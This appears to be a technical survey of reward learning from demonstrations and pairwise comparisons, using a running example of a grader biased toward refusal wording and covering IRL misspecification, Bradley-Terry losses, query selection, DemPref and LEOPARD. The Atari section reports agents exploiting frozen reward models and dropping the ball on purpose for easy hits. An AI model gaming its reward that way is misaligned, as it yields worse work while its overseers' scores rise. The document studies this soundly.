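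Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a learner can't rule out these silly explanations by preferring simple ones. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward together by the length of the shortest program that outputs them. The silly explanations are nearly as short as any explanation can be, because any program that outputs a planner and a reward can also compute the behaviour they lead to, and a few more lines turn that behaviour into "wants exactly this" or "wants nothing". The explanation that people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and in which situations. For example, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes what people will pay for goods, and it seems to do so more for chocolate than for wine. People's judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and the same person's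 can change from one occasion to the next.

The first step is close to a proof, as long as the programming language is a reasonable one. The second is a conjecture with a gap. Human behaviour is complicated however one describes it, so a reasonable explanation can be long and still be the shortest way to generate that behaviour. The theory that the laws of nature are trivial and everything that happens was in the universe's starting conditions also fits every observation, so the same argument would seem to show that physicists can't use simplicity to separate the laws from those conditions, which few physicists would accept.

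However, one part of the result doesn't depend on the second step. If we flip the sign of the reward and make the planner minimise it instead of maximising it, the predicted behaviour is the same and the code is barely longer, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

Assuming that people are usually better than chance at getting what they want rules out the opposite reward. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this normative, because they concern what counts as reasonable and can't come from observation alone. They think that people share many of them, which would explain why people often agree about each other's mistakes. The grader also needs a normative assumption, that refusal wording has no value in itself, and somebody has to supply it. Comparisons are one way to do so, but a person's answer to a comparison is also behaviour,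 so using it requires an assumption about how people answer.

### Learning the errors instead of assuming them

Shah and colleagues tested what a learner can infer from a few assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and that the learner either knows what the person wants in some of those tasks or knows only that the person is close to optimal.

The planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and predicts the person's actions. When the rewards for some tasks are known, the learner first trains the network to predict the person's behaviour on those tasks, biases included. It then freezes the network and, on each remaining task, adjusts the reward until the predicted actions match the observed ones. When no rewards are known, the learner trains the network and the rewards together and keeps the network close to optimal planning,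 which rules out a person who always picks the worst option.

For the grader, the known tasks could be prompts where the developer is sure that refusal wording makes a reply no better or worse. If the writers also use refusal wording 80 per cent of the time on these prompts, the learner can subtract 1.39 from v, which leaves zero. This works only if the writers' habit is equally strong on dangerous prompts. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of a constant planner is a strong one, since people probably have different biases in different tasks.

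In simulated navigation tasks, a learned planner could lead to better inferred rewards than a wrong assumption about the person's bias. But the neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this far outweighed the benefit of its flexibility. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of rationality did better overall. Shah and colleagues conclude that designers need to combine learning with what psychologists already know about biases. The networks date from 2019, so the trade-off may have changed, but designers still need to make at least one assumption.

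### How far a wrong model can mislead

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how wrong a learner's assumption about the demonstrator can safely be when data is unlimited. If the learner assumes that demonstrators always act optimally, that assumption must be exactly right. If it instead assumes that they follow the exponential rule, applied to the long-run value of each action, the learned reward still has the right optimal policies as long as the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often.

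The writers with the refusal habit fail this test because they produce more plain refusals than harmless answers, even though the two are equally good by people's own standard. As a result, only plain refusals get the highest fitted reward.

A grader must do more than identify the best reply, because developers also use it to rank everything else. Under the exponential rule, a wrong value of β is the only error that leaves the whole ranking of policies correct. This is reassuring for developers who set β to 1 without measuring it. The 20 per cent of random replies are not equivalent to a wrong β, because a lower β would shrink both weights by the same factor.

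Skalse and Abate also found that the learner must have the right discount factor and the right model of how actions lead to results. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) showed that, contrary to their earlier expectation, getting these nearly right does not guarantee a nearly right reward. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, for two rewards that rank all policies identically, to 1. If either the discount factor or the model is even slightly wrong, nothing guarantees that the inferred reward is less than 0.5 from the true one, a distance they consider very large.

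Potential shaping can turn a small error in the assumed discount factor into a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose the demonstrator's discount factor is 0.98 and the learner assumes 0.99. The learner can give one state a potential of 1,000 without changing its predictions. Entering the state adds 0.99 × 1,000 = 990 to the reward, and leaving it one step later subtracts 1,000, which the learner discounts to 990, so the two cancel. An agent that uses the true factor discounts the subtracted 1,000 to 980, so it gains 10 on every visit and has a reason to keep returning. With a potential of 100,000, it gains 1,000 per visit. The demonstrations don't limit the potential, so the error can be arbitrarily large.

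Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as misleading. In any model where behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including the exponential rule, opposite rewards can produce almost identical policies. In the grader, changing the weight on harm from −0.01 to +0.01 raises the predicted share of harmful replies from 49.75 to 50.25 per cent. A learner that sees a few hundred replies can't distinguish the two weights.

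These are worst cases over all possible reward functions, and many applications are far from them. The writers avoid harm 95 per cent of the time. If the true figure were 94 or 96 per cent, u would be −2.75 or −3.18, which makes little practical difference. A grader that scores single, whole replies also has no later steps to discount. The results matter more for robots, for long conversations scored turn by turn, and for features on which the demonstrators have only a slight preference. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the set of allowed reward functions may avoid some of the problems, provided the set still includes the true one. They also suggest combining demonstrations with other data, as Ibarz and colleagues did for Atari games.

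### Repairs that use only demonstrations

A mixture of good and bad demonstrators is the easiest flaw to repair. The learner jointly fits a separate β for each demonstrator and one shared set of weights. Both the careful and the careless writer's data then fit a weight of −2.31 for harm, with β about 2 for the careful writer and 1 for the careless one. But β measures how consistent a person is, so a habit can also raise it. If two writers are equally harmless and one uses refusal wording in 99 per cent of replies and the other in 50 per cent, the first gets the higher β and v comes out positive. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general weakness of likelihood methods, which tend to give high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often.

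Another approach is to rank the demonstrations. T-REX, introduced in 2019, takes imperfect demonstrations ranked roughly by quality and trains a reward function to give the better ones higher total reward. If the reward function captures why some demonstrations are better than others, it can also give high scores to behaviour better than any of them. Cao and colleagues say ranking methods can produce policies that match or surpass the best demonstration, but they consider reliable rankings expensive to collect.

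D-REX (2020) produces the ranking automatically. It trains a policy to copy the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the policy's actions, and assumes that more noise means worse behaviour. This assumption is sensible for a robot that is doing roughly the right thing. For the grader, it would preserve the bias, because noise removes the writers' habits as well as their skill. Compared with fully random replies, the writers' own replies are 45 percentage points lower on harm and 30 points higher on refusal wording, so a reward that gives less noisy replies higher scores will favour both changes.

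Rankings also work only if some demonstrators are better than others. Kim and colleagues point out that demonstrators may be equally good overall but specialise in different things. Their method keeps every reward function under which each demonstrator does well enough, rather than choosing the one that makes the demonstrations most likely.

For each demonstrator k, the developer declares a number ε_k, an upper limit on how far that person falls short of the best possible behaviour. The learner takes a candidate reward function, computes the highest average reward that any policy could earn under it, and subtracts the average reward that demonstrator k earns. If the difference is at most ε_k, the candidate is feasible for that demonstrator. The feasible reward set contains the candidates that are feasible for every demonstrator. All candidates share a common scale, since otherwise a reward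 function could qualify just by having tiny values. The conditions are linear, so a standard linear-programming solver can handle small problems.

Suppose one writer gives 800 plain refusals and another gives 200 harmless answers without refusal wording. Refusal wording then appears in 80 per cent of the pooled replies, and maximum likelihood sets v to 1.39. If the developer instead declares both writers optimal, with ε = 0, the first writer's replies require v to be zero or more and the second's require it to be zero or less, so v must be exactly zero, however many replies each wrote.

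Kim and colleagues prove that a new demonstrator can only shrink the feasible set or leave it unchanged. It shrinks whenever the new ε is smaller than that person's largest shortfall under any reward still in the set. They also bound the remaining error, which they measure as the largest shortfall that a truly optimal demonstrator would have under any surviving reward. One bound is

error ≤ (distance between d and d*) + ε,

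where d records how often a weighted mixture of the demonstrators takes each action in each state, d* records the same for an optimal demonstrator, and ε is the mixture's average declared shortfall. The learner may use whichever mixture gives the smallest total.

Their other bound requires demonstrators varied enough that at least one demonstrator's limit excludes each seriously wrong reward, but none of them has to be close to optimal. The limits must also be nearly exact, because a declared ε that is much too large excludes very little. Both bounds assume that no ε is too small, since that could exclude the true reward.

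Kim and colleagues first tested the feasible-set method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, where each simulated demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the error of the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043, while the error of a maximum-entropy method fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. When each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so that the final one was optimal, the error reached 0.002 with the feasible-set method and 0.330 with maximum entropy.

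They then adapted the method to a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and a set of arithmetic tasks that required five tools. Each of five simulated demonstrators used one tool correctly and wrote dummy calls for the rest. The test measured how often the learned scores ranked a correct response above one with at most one mistake. The feasible-set method's scores did so 70 per cent of the time on average, and maximum entropy's did so 32 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. When the data include all five demonstrators, four of them write a dummy call for any given tool, so a method that rewards frequent behaviour learns to score the dummy call above the correct one.

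These demonstrators each had a different gap in their knowledge. A flaw that all the writers share is harder for a grader to handle. Suppose every writer gives harmful help 5 per cent of the time and uses refusal wording 80 per cent of the time, and rewards are scaled so that the best and worst replies are 1 apart. By people's own standard, the writers fall short by 0.05. If the developer declares exactly this shortfall, the only feasible reward gives refusal wording no weight (v = 0), which removes the bias. If the developer declares 0.1, rewards in which v is half the size of u are also feasible. At 0.2, even a reward that depends only on refusal wording is feasible.

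When several rewards remain, Kim and colleagues choose the one that scores the demonstrators furthest above a baseline policy, such as the language model before fine-tuning. If that model gives harmful help as rarely as the writers but apologises less, this rule selects the largest v that the limits allow. The result therefore depends on ε. They acknowledge that developers may not know ε, and suggest starting with a large value and lowering it while checking performance on separate validation data. For a grader, that data would need to include judgements of harm that don't come from the same writers.

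## Correcting the reward with pairwise comparisons

The grader from the first stage scores a plain refusal 1.39 higher than a harmless answer, although people consider the two equally good. Asking people which of the two replies is better would expose this mistake, but collecting more replies from the same writers would not.

### The refinement loop

Refinement starts from the reward function and the policy learned from demonstrations, and then repeats four steps:

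1. The policy produces new trajectories. For the grader, these are replies from a language model trained on the example replies.
2. People compare pairs of these trajectories.
3. The learner adjusts the reward model to fit all the judgements collected so far.
4. The policy trains on the adjusted reward and goes back to step 1.

Christiano and colleagues ran these steps in parallel, starting from an untrained policy instead of demonstrations. They asked for comparisons most often at the beginning, and the rate fell by about half each time the total training time doubled.

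They also tried collecting every comparison at the start, with poor results. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up the same volley indefinitely. The early clips showed only part of what the agent would later do, so the reward model learned only part of the true reward.

A developer who needs the grader but not the policy could skip step 4. All the replies would then come from one language model, so the comparisons would reveal little about mistakes that only other models make.

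### The loss and its gradient

Step 3 minimises a loss, which is a number that grows as the reward model's predictions get worse. For one pair, let P be the Bradley-Terry probability that people prefer A to B. The label μ is 1 if the judge chose A, 0 if the judge chose B and 0.5 if the judge called them equal. Then

loss = −μ · log P − (1 − μ) · log(1 − P),

and the learner adds this up over all the pairs. If the trajectories are clips from a game or a robot, R(A) is the sum of the rewards for each step in clip A. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, presents this as the canonical way to train a reward model for a language model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that it amounts to logistic regression, a standard statistical method, applied to differences in reward.

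The gradient is simple. When the difference R(A) − R(B) grows slightly, P grows at the rate P · (1 − P). The loss therefore changes at the rate −μ · (1 − P) + (1 − μ) · P, which simplifies to P − μ. Training moves in the direction that lowers the loss, so each comparison changes each weight by

η · (μ − P) · (feature's value in A − feature's value in B),

where η is the learning rate, a number that sets the size of the steps. As in maximum-entropy IRL, the learner corrects the gap between what people did and what the model predicted. In a neural network, the difference between the gradients of the two scores takes the place of the difference in features.

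Suppose a judge sees a plain refusal (A) and a harmless answer (B) and calls them equal. The grader scores the refusal 1.39 higher, so it predicts a probability of 0.8 that the judge prefers the refusal. The label is 0.5, so μ − P = −0.3. The replies differ only in refusal wording, so v falls by 0.3 · η and u stays the same. With η = 1, v drops from 1.39 to 1.09. A second judgement like this lowers v by another 0.25 and a third by 0.20, because the prediction gets closer to the label each time.

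Other pairs have very different effects. Each row below starts from the weights fitted to the demonstrations, with η = 1.

| A | B | Judgement | P | Change in u | Change in v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | Harmless answer | Equal | 0.80 | 0 | −0.30 |
| Harmless answer | Harmful help that opens with a refusal | A is better | 0.83 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| Plain refusal | Harmful help that opens with a refusal | A is better | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0 |
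| Plain refusal | Plain harmful help | A is better | 0.99 | −0.01 | +0.01 |

In the last row, the bias grows a little even though the judge is right, because the winning refusal contains an apology and the apology gets part of the credit. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns more generally that if every rejected reply is obviously bad, the reward model may learn only a coarse preference for refusals or for a certain format. The correction in the first row is 23 times larger, but a developer gets it only by asking people to compare two safe replies.

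### Equal judgements

The simplest way to record a tie is to label the pair 0.5. Christiano et al. and Ibarz et al. both did this, and they discarded pairs that the judge couldn't compare.

Most preference datasets for language models don't allow ties, so judges have to pick a winner even when they see no difference. If they pick at random, v rises by 0.2 after half of these judgements and falls by 0.8 after the other half. The average change is still −0.3, but the individual changes are noisier, so the learner needs more comparisons to estimate it.

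A third option is to give ties a probability of their own. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, use a model from 1967 in which

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + θ · exp(R(B))).

Swapping A and B in the formula gives the probability of preferring B, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. At θ = 1 there are no ties and the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. At θ = 5, people call two equally good replies a tie 67 per cent of the time.

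Liu and colleagues prove that if people judge this way, forcing a choice makes differences in reward look smaller than they are. For example, if the true rewards of two replies differ by 2 and θ = 5, people prefer the better one 60 per cent of the time and the worse one 3 per cent of the time, and otherwise can't decide. If they settle the undecided cases at random, the better reply wins 79 per cent of the comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry model infers a difference of only 1.3. Labelling the ties 0.5 shrinks the difference just as much, because the average loss is the same. The model still infers equal rewards for equally good replies, so the shrinkage doesn't add to the bias in v. But small differences shrink by a larger proportion than big ones, which matters to a developer who has to set a cutoff.

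In their experiments, language models fine-tuned with the tie model did better than those fine-tuned with the standard one. Other language models supplied the tie labels because human comparisons with ties are scarce. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a video generation paper, uses the tie model with θ = 5 and reports that the standard model often gives tied videos clearly different rewards. For the grader, the tie model with θ = 5 would lower v by 0.40 after the first equal judgement, compared with 0.30 for the standard loss.

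Bıyık and colleagues tested the same model, written in different notation, with θ at about 2.7. When their simulated users could choose "About Equal", they gave fewer wrong answers and the learner needed fewer questions.

### Choosing the pairs

Drawing pairs at random is the simplest method, as *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) notes, and takes no computation, but it wastes judgements. If the language model gives the four types of reply in the proportions that the first fit predicts, 62 per cent of random pairs will contain two replies of the same type, which provide no information about the grader's two weights. Another 29 per cent will pair a plain refusal with a harmless answer. Only 1.5 per cent will pair a harmless answer with a reply that apologises and then helps, so random choice can easily miss errors in how the grader scores rare behaviour.

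Christiano and colleagues used the reward model's uncertainty to choose which pairs people would compare. They trained three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons, generated ten times as many pairs as they needed, and showed people those on which the three predictions differed most. This method requires training several models, and in some tasks it led to worse performance than choosing pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues found that it brought no improvement and slowed down training, so they went back to random pairs.

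*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) searches an existing collection of trajectories for the pairs with the most disagreement, so the method doesn't require new behaviour from the agent. The search is quick because a computer can score all the candidate pairs in parallel.

Measuring disagreement between reward models can't reveal an error they all share. After 2,000 demonstrations from the writers with the refusal habit, the plausible reward models all give similar but wrong estimates, between 0.78 and 0.82, of the chance that people prefer a refusal to a harmless answer.

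Volume removal uses a probability distribution over reward functions. After each answer, every reward function loses probability in proportion to how badly it predicted that answer, and the distribution is then rescaled to sum to one. The learner picks the pair with the largest expected total loss of probability before rescaling. This favours pairs whose two answers are equally likely under the current distribution.

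*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) identified a flaw in that rule. If the two trajectories are identical, every reward function predicts a 50 per cent chance of either answer, so any answer removes half of the probability. No pair of different trajectories can remove more, yet an answer about identical trajectories contains no information, since rescaling restores the original distribution exactly. The method works in practice because the best pair is hard to find and the optimiser usually returns another one. Even then, it tends to pick pairs that people struggle to tell apart.

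Information gain fixes this by subtracting the judge's uncertainty from the learner's:

gain = (uncertainty about the answer, given what the learner knows) − (average uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the reward function).

Both terms are in bits. For identical trajectories, the two terms are both 1, so the gain is zero. If half of the plausible reward functions strongly favour A and the other half strongly favour B, the first term is 1 and the second is close to zero, so the gain is nearly 1 bit. The computation takes about as long as it does for volume removal.

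Bıyık and colleagues compared the two methods in simulation and with people. Fifteen participants answered questions about a simulated car and a robot that throws objects into baskets, and twelve answered questions about a real robot arm. For each task, each person saw 15 questions from each method, in random order. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. They were also asked about the final behaviour of the car and the throwing robot, and they preferred the behaviour learned from those questions. A drawback is that easy questions can make people think the robot has learned less than it has.

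For a biased grader, however, information gain has two weaknesses. First, equally good replies are hard to compare. If the learner considered v = 0 and v = 1.39 equally plausible, asking people to compare a refusal with a harmless answer would yield only 0.07 bits, or 0.09 if they could answer "About Equal". Second, the learner calculates the gain from its own beliefs. After the 2,000 demonstrations it has practically ruled out v = 0, so its expected gain from that comparison is less than a thousandth of a bit, and no other pair would yield much more. Bıyık and colleagues prove that such a learner should stop once the cost of every possible question exceeds its expected gain. With these beliefs, even a tiny cost would make it stop before it asked anything.

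Choosing pairs at random would include the revealing comparison 29 per cent of the time, however confident the learner was. Volume removal would also find it, provided the developer excluded pairs of the same type, because its predicted probability of 0.8 is the closest to even among the remaining pairs.

*APReL* (2021), a software library for choosing comparisons, includes all three active methods and some others. One of them selects pairs that would reveal the largest loss from following the wrong reward function. This suits a robot that only has to find the best behaviour, but a grader also has to rank mediocre and bad behaviour.

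### DemPref

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, combined Bayesian IRL with volume removal in a method called DemPref. Bıyık and colleagues later added information gain. The reward is a weighted sum of features that the designer supplies, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars. The learner starts with a flat prior over all weights up to a fixed overall size. The demonstrations then change the probability of a set of weights w to a value proportional to

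exp(β · w · Φ),

where β is the rationality coefficient, Φ is the list of total feature values in the demonstrations, and w · Φ is the reward that the weights w give them. Each comparison then multiplies this by the Bradley-Terry probability of the judge's answer.

The formula leaves out the normalising sum Z, which depends on the weights. This saves computation, but the belief then favours weights that reward whatever is common in the demonstrations, even if every other trajectory contains just as much of it. For the grader, the belief would favour a positive v even if the writers used refusal wording only half the time.

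In simulation, the researchers measured how closely the learned weights matched the true weights in direction. One demonstration and 10 comparisons did as well as 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in a moon-landing game and 20 with a robot arm. With the arm, however, three demonstrations gave worse results than one, though still better than none. Palan and colleagues explain that good demonstrations were harder to produce for the arm, and that several poor ones made the learner more confident in the wrong weights.

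They also tested a way to make better use of a poor demonstration. The learner shows it alongside two new trajectories, asks the person to rank all three, and uses the top-ranked one in place of the demonstration in the next question. In the driving task, when the learner started from a poor demonstration, 10 of these questions achieved more than 25 ordinary comparisons.

Bıyık limits the method to rewards that are stationary and unimodal, which roughly means that people's preferences don't change over time or fall into several distinct groups. The preferences of judges with conflicting views on refusals would not be unimodal.

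In the user study, 15 people trained a robot arm with seven joints to move its gripper as close as possible to a goal while avoiding a block and staying low over the table. Each participant used two methods, in an order that the researchers varied. For Bayesian IRL, participants gave five demonstrations by steering the arm from a keyboard. For DemPref, they gave one demonstration and answered 15 comparisons chosen by volume removal. The researchers picked these numbers because a simulated user had done about equally well with both. They then trained a policy on each learned reward and had the real arm perform the task three times in a changed layout.

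Participants thought the robot trained with DemPref did the task better and said they would rather use DemPref in future (p = 0.02 for both). They did not find DemPref significantly easier to use. Each comparison took about 45 seconds to generate, and several participants complained about the wait. One found the comparison questions hard to understand.

The IRL robot did surprisingly badly, and in many cases it didn't even try to reach the goal. Palan and colleagues found that in several of these cases IRL had given too much weight to avoiding the block. This did little harm in the training layout, but in one of the test layouts the block was closer to the robot, and the learned penalty for going near the block outweighed the reward for reaching the goal.

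The study can't show that the comparisons corrected the excessive weight on avoidance, because DemPref both added 15 comparisons and used four fewer demonstrations than IRL. Many participants struggled to steer the arm, so having fewer poor demonstrations may account for some of the improvement. A third group with five demonstrations and 15 comparisons would have tested whether comparisons can undo the bias once the learner has it. Palan and colleagues also expect that better features and more varied training layouts would have helped IRL.

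### Comparisons and demonstrations in Atari

DemPref learns a few weights on features that a designer chose. Ibarz and colleagues instead represented the reward with a neural network that takes the screen image as input. They tested it on nine Atari games and hid the score from both the agent and the reward model. The agent first learned to imitate three to nine recorded games by an expert. It then trained for 50 million steps on the reward model, which learned from comparisons of clips 1.7 seconds long. The largest schedule had 6,800 comparisons, 500 of them at the start, and the smallest had about 1,100.

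About 1,000 comparisons were enough for the agent to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. The demonstrations helped most in four games, three of which the researchers picked because they are hard to explore. In the fourth, Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and 1,100 comparisons did better than one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single playthrough, made a significant difference.

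In the racing game Enduro, the expert averaged only 641 points, and the demonstrations hurt performance. Agents trained on comparisons alone reached about 1,600, while agents that also had demonstrations, and automatic comparisons that favoured the demonstrations, reached about 1,200. More comparisons raised the score only when the agent had no demonstrations. The training method kept the demonstrations in the agent's memory permanently and penalised it for departing from them. A reviewer of Ibarz and colleagues' paper objected that bad demonstrations would therefore keep misdirecting the policy even when the comparisons favoured something better. The researchers tried phasing out the penalty, which raised scores in Enduro but lowered them in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent depended on its demonstrations.

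Unlike in Enduro, where the policy was biased, the bias in Breakout was in the reward. A strong Breakout player digs a tunnel through the bricks and bounces the ball behind the wall, but the expert never did this. The automatic comparisons therefore taught the reward model to prefer the expert's weaker style, and the agent's score dropped.

Most of the runs used a simulated judge that made no mistakes. Human judges made mistakes in 5 to 10 per cent of comparisons, which mattered little except in Montezuma's Revenge. The human judges also cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring in Pong and Breakout, so the agent sometimes dropped the ball on purpose to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game doesn't deduct points for this, and the agent became passive. Comparisons can therefore introduce new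 biases as well as correct old ones.

Ibarz and colleagues also froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found behaviour that the reward model scored too highly, and the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed. They saw lasting exploitation of this kind only with frozen models. When comparisons continued during training, judges could mark the behaviour down as soon as it became common. A developer who trains a language model against a fixed grader and then tests it with the same grader could likewise see the scores rise while the replies get worse.

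## Learning from demonstrations and comparisons at once

Some researchers prefer joint learning, which fits one reward function to the demonstrations and comparisons at the same time. They reject learning from demonstrations first and comparisons second, because each stage then uses only one of the two kinds of evidence.

### What two stages lose

In the first stage the learner has no comparisons, so they can't guide the agent's early exploration. In the second stage the loss no longer uses the demonstrations, so the reward model can forget what only the demonstrations showed. Brown and colleagues add that the model may never have learned this if the agent explored too little in the first stage.

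Suppose the grader has learned from demonstrations to penalise harm, and every later comparison is between two safe replies. These comparisons don't change the harm weight u in the two-weight grader. But a neural network uses the same parameters for both features, so training it on refusal wording can also shift its scores for harm, and no later example would correct the shift.

In *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out that language-model developers usually train the policy to copy the demonstrations and then fit the reward model to comparisons alone. The reward model therefore misses whatever the demonstrations reveal about people's preferences.

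In *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested the two-stage order on eight simulated robot-arm tasks, with one demonstration and 200 comparisons per task. Learning from the comparisons alone gave an average success rate of 42 per cent. Training the policy to copy the demonstration first gave 41 per cent, and training the reward model on the demonstration first gave 31 per cent. Gao and colleagues think the networks overfitted to the demonstration. One demonstration is very few, and a broader set might have made a better first stage.

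### One likelihood for all the feedback

Jeon and colleagues' reward-rational choice framework already provides a method for joint learning. For each kind of feedback, it specifies the set of options and a grounding function, which translates the person's choice into a trajectory so that the learner can compute its reward. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) lists the sets and functions for several kinds of feedback. When a person corrects a robot's movement, for example, the options are the possible changes, and the grounding function adds the chosen change to the original trajectory. Demonstrations and comparisons need no translation because the person chooses a trajectory directly.

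The learner multiplies the probabilities of all the choices,

P(all feedback | R) = P(c₁ | R, β₁) × P(c₂ | R, β₂) × …,

and looks for the reward function R that makes the product largest. In logarithms the product becomes a sum, so each piece of feedback adds its own gradient. Multiplying assumes that the pieces are independent once the reward is known. A shared habit breaks this assumption, since 1,000 replies from writers who all over-apologise count as 1,000 separate pieces of evidence that apologies are good.

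Each source can have its own rationality coefficient, which affects how far the learner trusts it. Suppose the developer has the 1,000 demonstrations from writers with the refusal habit and 2,000 comparisons from judges who follow people's own standard (u = −2, v = 0) with β = 1. Half of the comparisons are between a plain refusal and a harmless answer, and the judges split evenly on these. The other half are between a plain refusal and harmful help that opens with a refusal, and the judges choose the refusal 88 per cent of the time. The joint fit then depends on the β that the learner assumes for the writers:

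| β assumed for the writers | u | v | v as a share of the penalty for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.44 | +0.12 | 5% |
| 1 | −2.38 | +0.62 | 26% |
| 1.47 | −2.00 | +0.59 | 29% |
| 10 | −0.38 | +0.14 | 36% |

The demonstrations alone give a share of 47 per cent for any β, because β only rescales both weights. At β = 10 the learner assumes the writers make almost no mistakes, and the comparisons remove little of the bias. At β = 0.1 the estimate depends almost entirely on the comparisons.

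*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) examines this choice in simulations and a user study. Overestimating people's rationality seriously damaged the learned reward. Fitting β to real data for each type of feedback worked better than using a default value, even when people had systematic biases that the exponential rule doesn't describe.

In the third row of the table, the developer knows the true penalty for harm and can work out that writers who give harmful help 5 per cent of the time have a β of 1.47. With that value the joint fit gets u exactly right, but v stays at 0.59, because a single β per source can't represent writers who are reliable about harm and biased about refusals.

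The same study found that comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when people acted very suboptimally, even with the same β for both. This is probably because a very suboptimal demonstration is close to a random draw from thousands of mediocre trajectories, while a comparison can be between a very good trajectory and a very bad one.

### LEOPARD

Reward-rational choice is hard to apply to demonstrations because the set of options contains every possible trajectory. It also has no natural way to represent an example of failure. Brown and colleagues designed LEOPARD (Learning Estimated Objectives from Preferences And Ranked Demonstrations) to avoid both problems. It uses only trajectories that the learner already has, and puts them in order:

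- Good demonstrations rank above everything the agent has done.
- Failed demonstrations rank below everything the agent has done.
- If somebody has ranked the demonstrations among themselves, that ranking applies too.
- Each comparison is a separate ordering of two trajectories.

T-REX, by contrast, only ranks demonstrations against each other. For every trajectory τ that has others below it in an ordering, LEOPARD computes

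P = exp(β · R(τ)) / (exp(β · R(τ)) + sum of exp(β · R(τ′)) over every τ′ ranked below τ),

and adds −log P to the loss. With one trajectory below τ, this is the Bradley-Terry model. If a demonstration has a reward of 2 and the agent's three trajectories have rewards of 0, 0 and 1, then P is 0.61 and the demonstration adds 0.49 to the loss. The loss also includes a penalty for abrupt changes in reward from one step to the next, which makes the reward easier for the agent to learn from.

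The agent starts with random actions and goes through the refinement loop, but in every round the learner fits the reward model to both the demonstrations and the comparisons. It weights each source by how much data it contains, so 1,000 comparisons count for more than one demonstration.

A simpler loss would only require the demonstrations as a group to beat the agent's trajectories. Brown and colleagues show that this creates a feedback loop. The gradient raises each demonstration's reward in proportion to the probability the model already assigns to a person choosing it, so a random preference in the untrained network grows stronger. With LEOPARD's loss, each pair in the wrong order adds at least log 2 (about 0.69), so a total loss below that guarantees that the reward function matches every ordering.

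Brown and colleagues tested LEOPARD on four simulated tasks: running as a half-cheetah, running as an ant, landing a spacecraft, and crossing a grid without walking off a cliff. One baseline was maximum-entropy IRL with a neural network, followed by learning from comparisons. The other was adversarial imitation learning with preferences (AILP), which Taranovic and colleagues introduced in 2022. AILP trains one reward model with two losses. One loss comes from a classifier that separates demonstrations from the agent's behaviour, as in GAIL, and the other comes from comparisons. Gao and colleagues suggest that the two losses may conflict.

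Each score below is the average of 16 runs with different random seeds, except on the cliff task, where some runs are excluded. Baseline scores are the best from several training settings.

| Method and feedback | Half-cheetah | Cliff | Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEOPARD, both | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| IRL, then comparisons | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |
| AILP, both | 25 | −172 | −684 | 150 |
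| LEOPARD, demonstrations only | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| IRL, demonstrations only | 1,790 | 849 | −159 | 1,780 |

With both kinds of feedback, LEOPARD scored highest on every task by a wide margin. The AILP scores come from a reduced version of the method, without its initial exploration phase or its way of choosing pairs. On the cliff task, Brown and colleagues excluded runs with extremely low scores. This removed 2 of LEOPARD's 16 runs and 7 of the 16 runs used for the two-stage method's score of 1, so the exclusions probably made the two-stage method look better than it was.

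The two-stage method also did worse than IRL trained on demonstrations alone in all four tasks. Forgetting would explain this, but the demonstration-only runs had twice as many demonstrations, and the second stage may have been badly tuned. Halving the demonstrations and adding comparisons hurt LEOPARD's performance much less, and improved it on two of the tasks. Running the two-stage method with the full set of demonstrations would have helped separate these explanations.

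No mix of feedback was best on every task. Good demonstrations alone worked best on the lander and the ant, while good demonstrations plus comparisons worked best on the half-cheetah. On the cliff task, good and failed demonstrations together scored 883, and comparisons alone scored −252. Using all three kinds of feedback lowered the half-cheetah's score from 5,650 to 3,640 and the ant's from 2,630 to 1,580. Each mix divided a fixed budget among its kinds of feedback, so including failed demonstrations meant using less of the others.

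All of the feedback was synthetic. A program answered the comparisons by applying the Bradley-Terry model to the true reward, and the good demonstrations came from the best of several agents trained on that reward. The experiment therefore compares ways of using feedback that fits the assumptions, and doesn't test how they handle errors like those caused by a demonstrator's habits or false beliefs.

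### Joint learning for language models

Li and colleagues' method for language models looks for the reward function R that maximises

w · (log-likelihood of the demonstrations under the policy π_R) + (log-likelihood of the comparisons under R).

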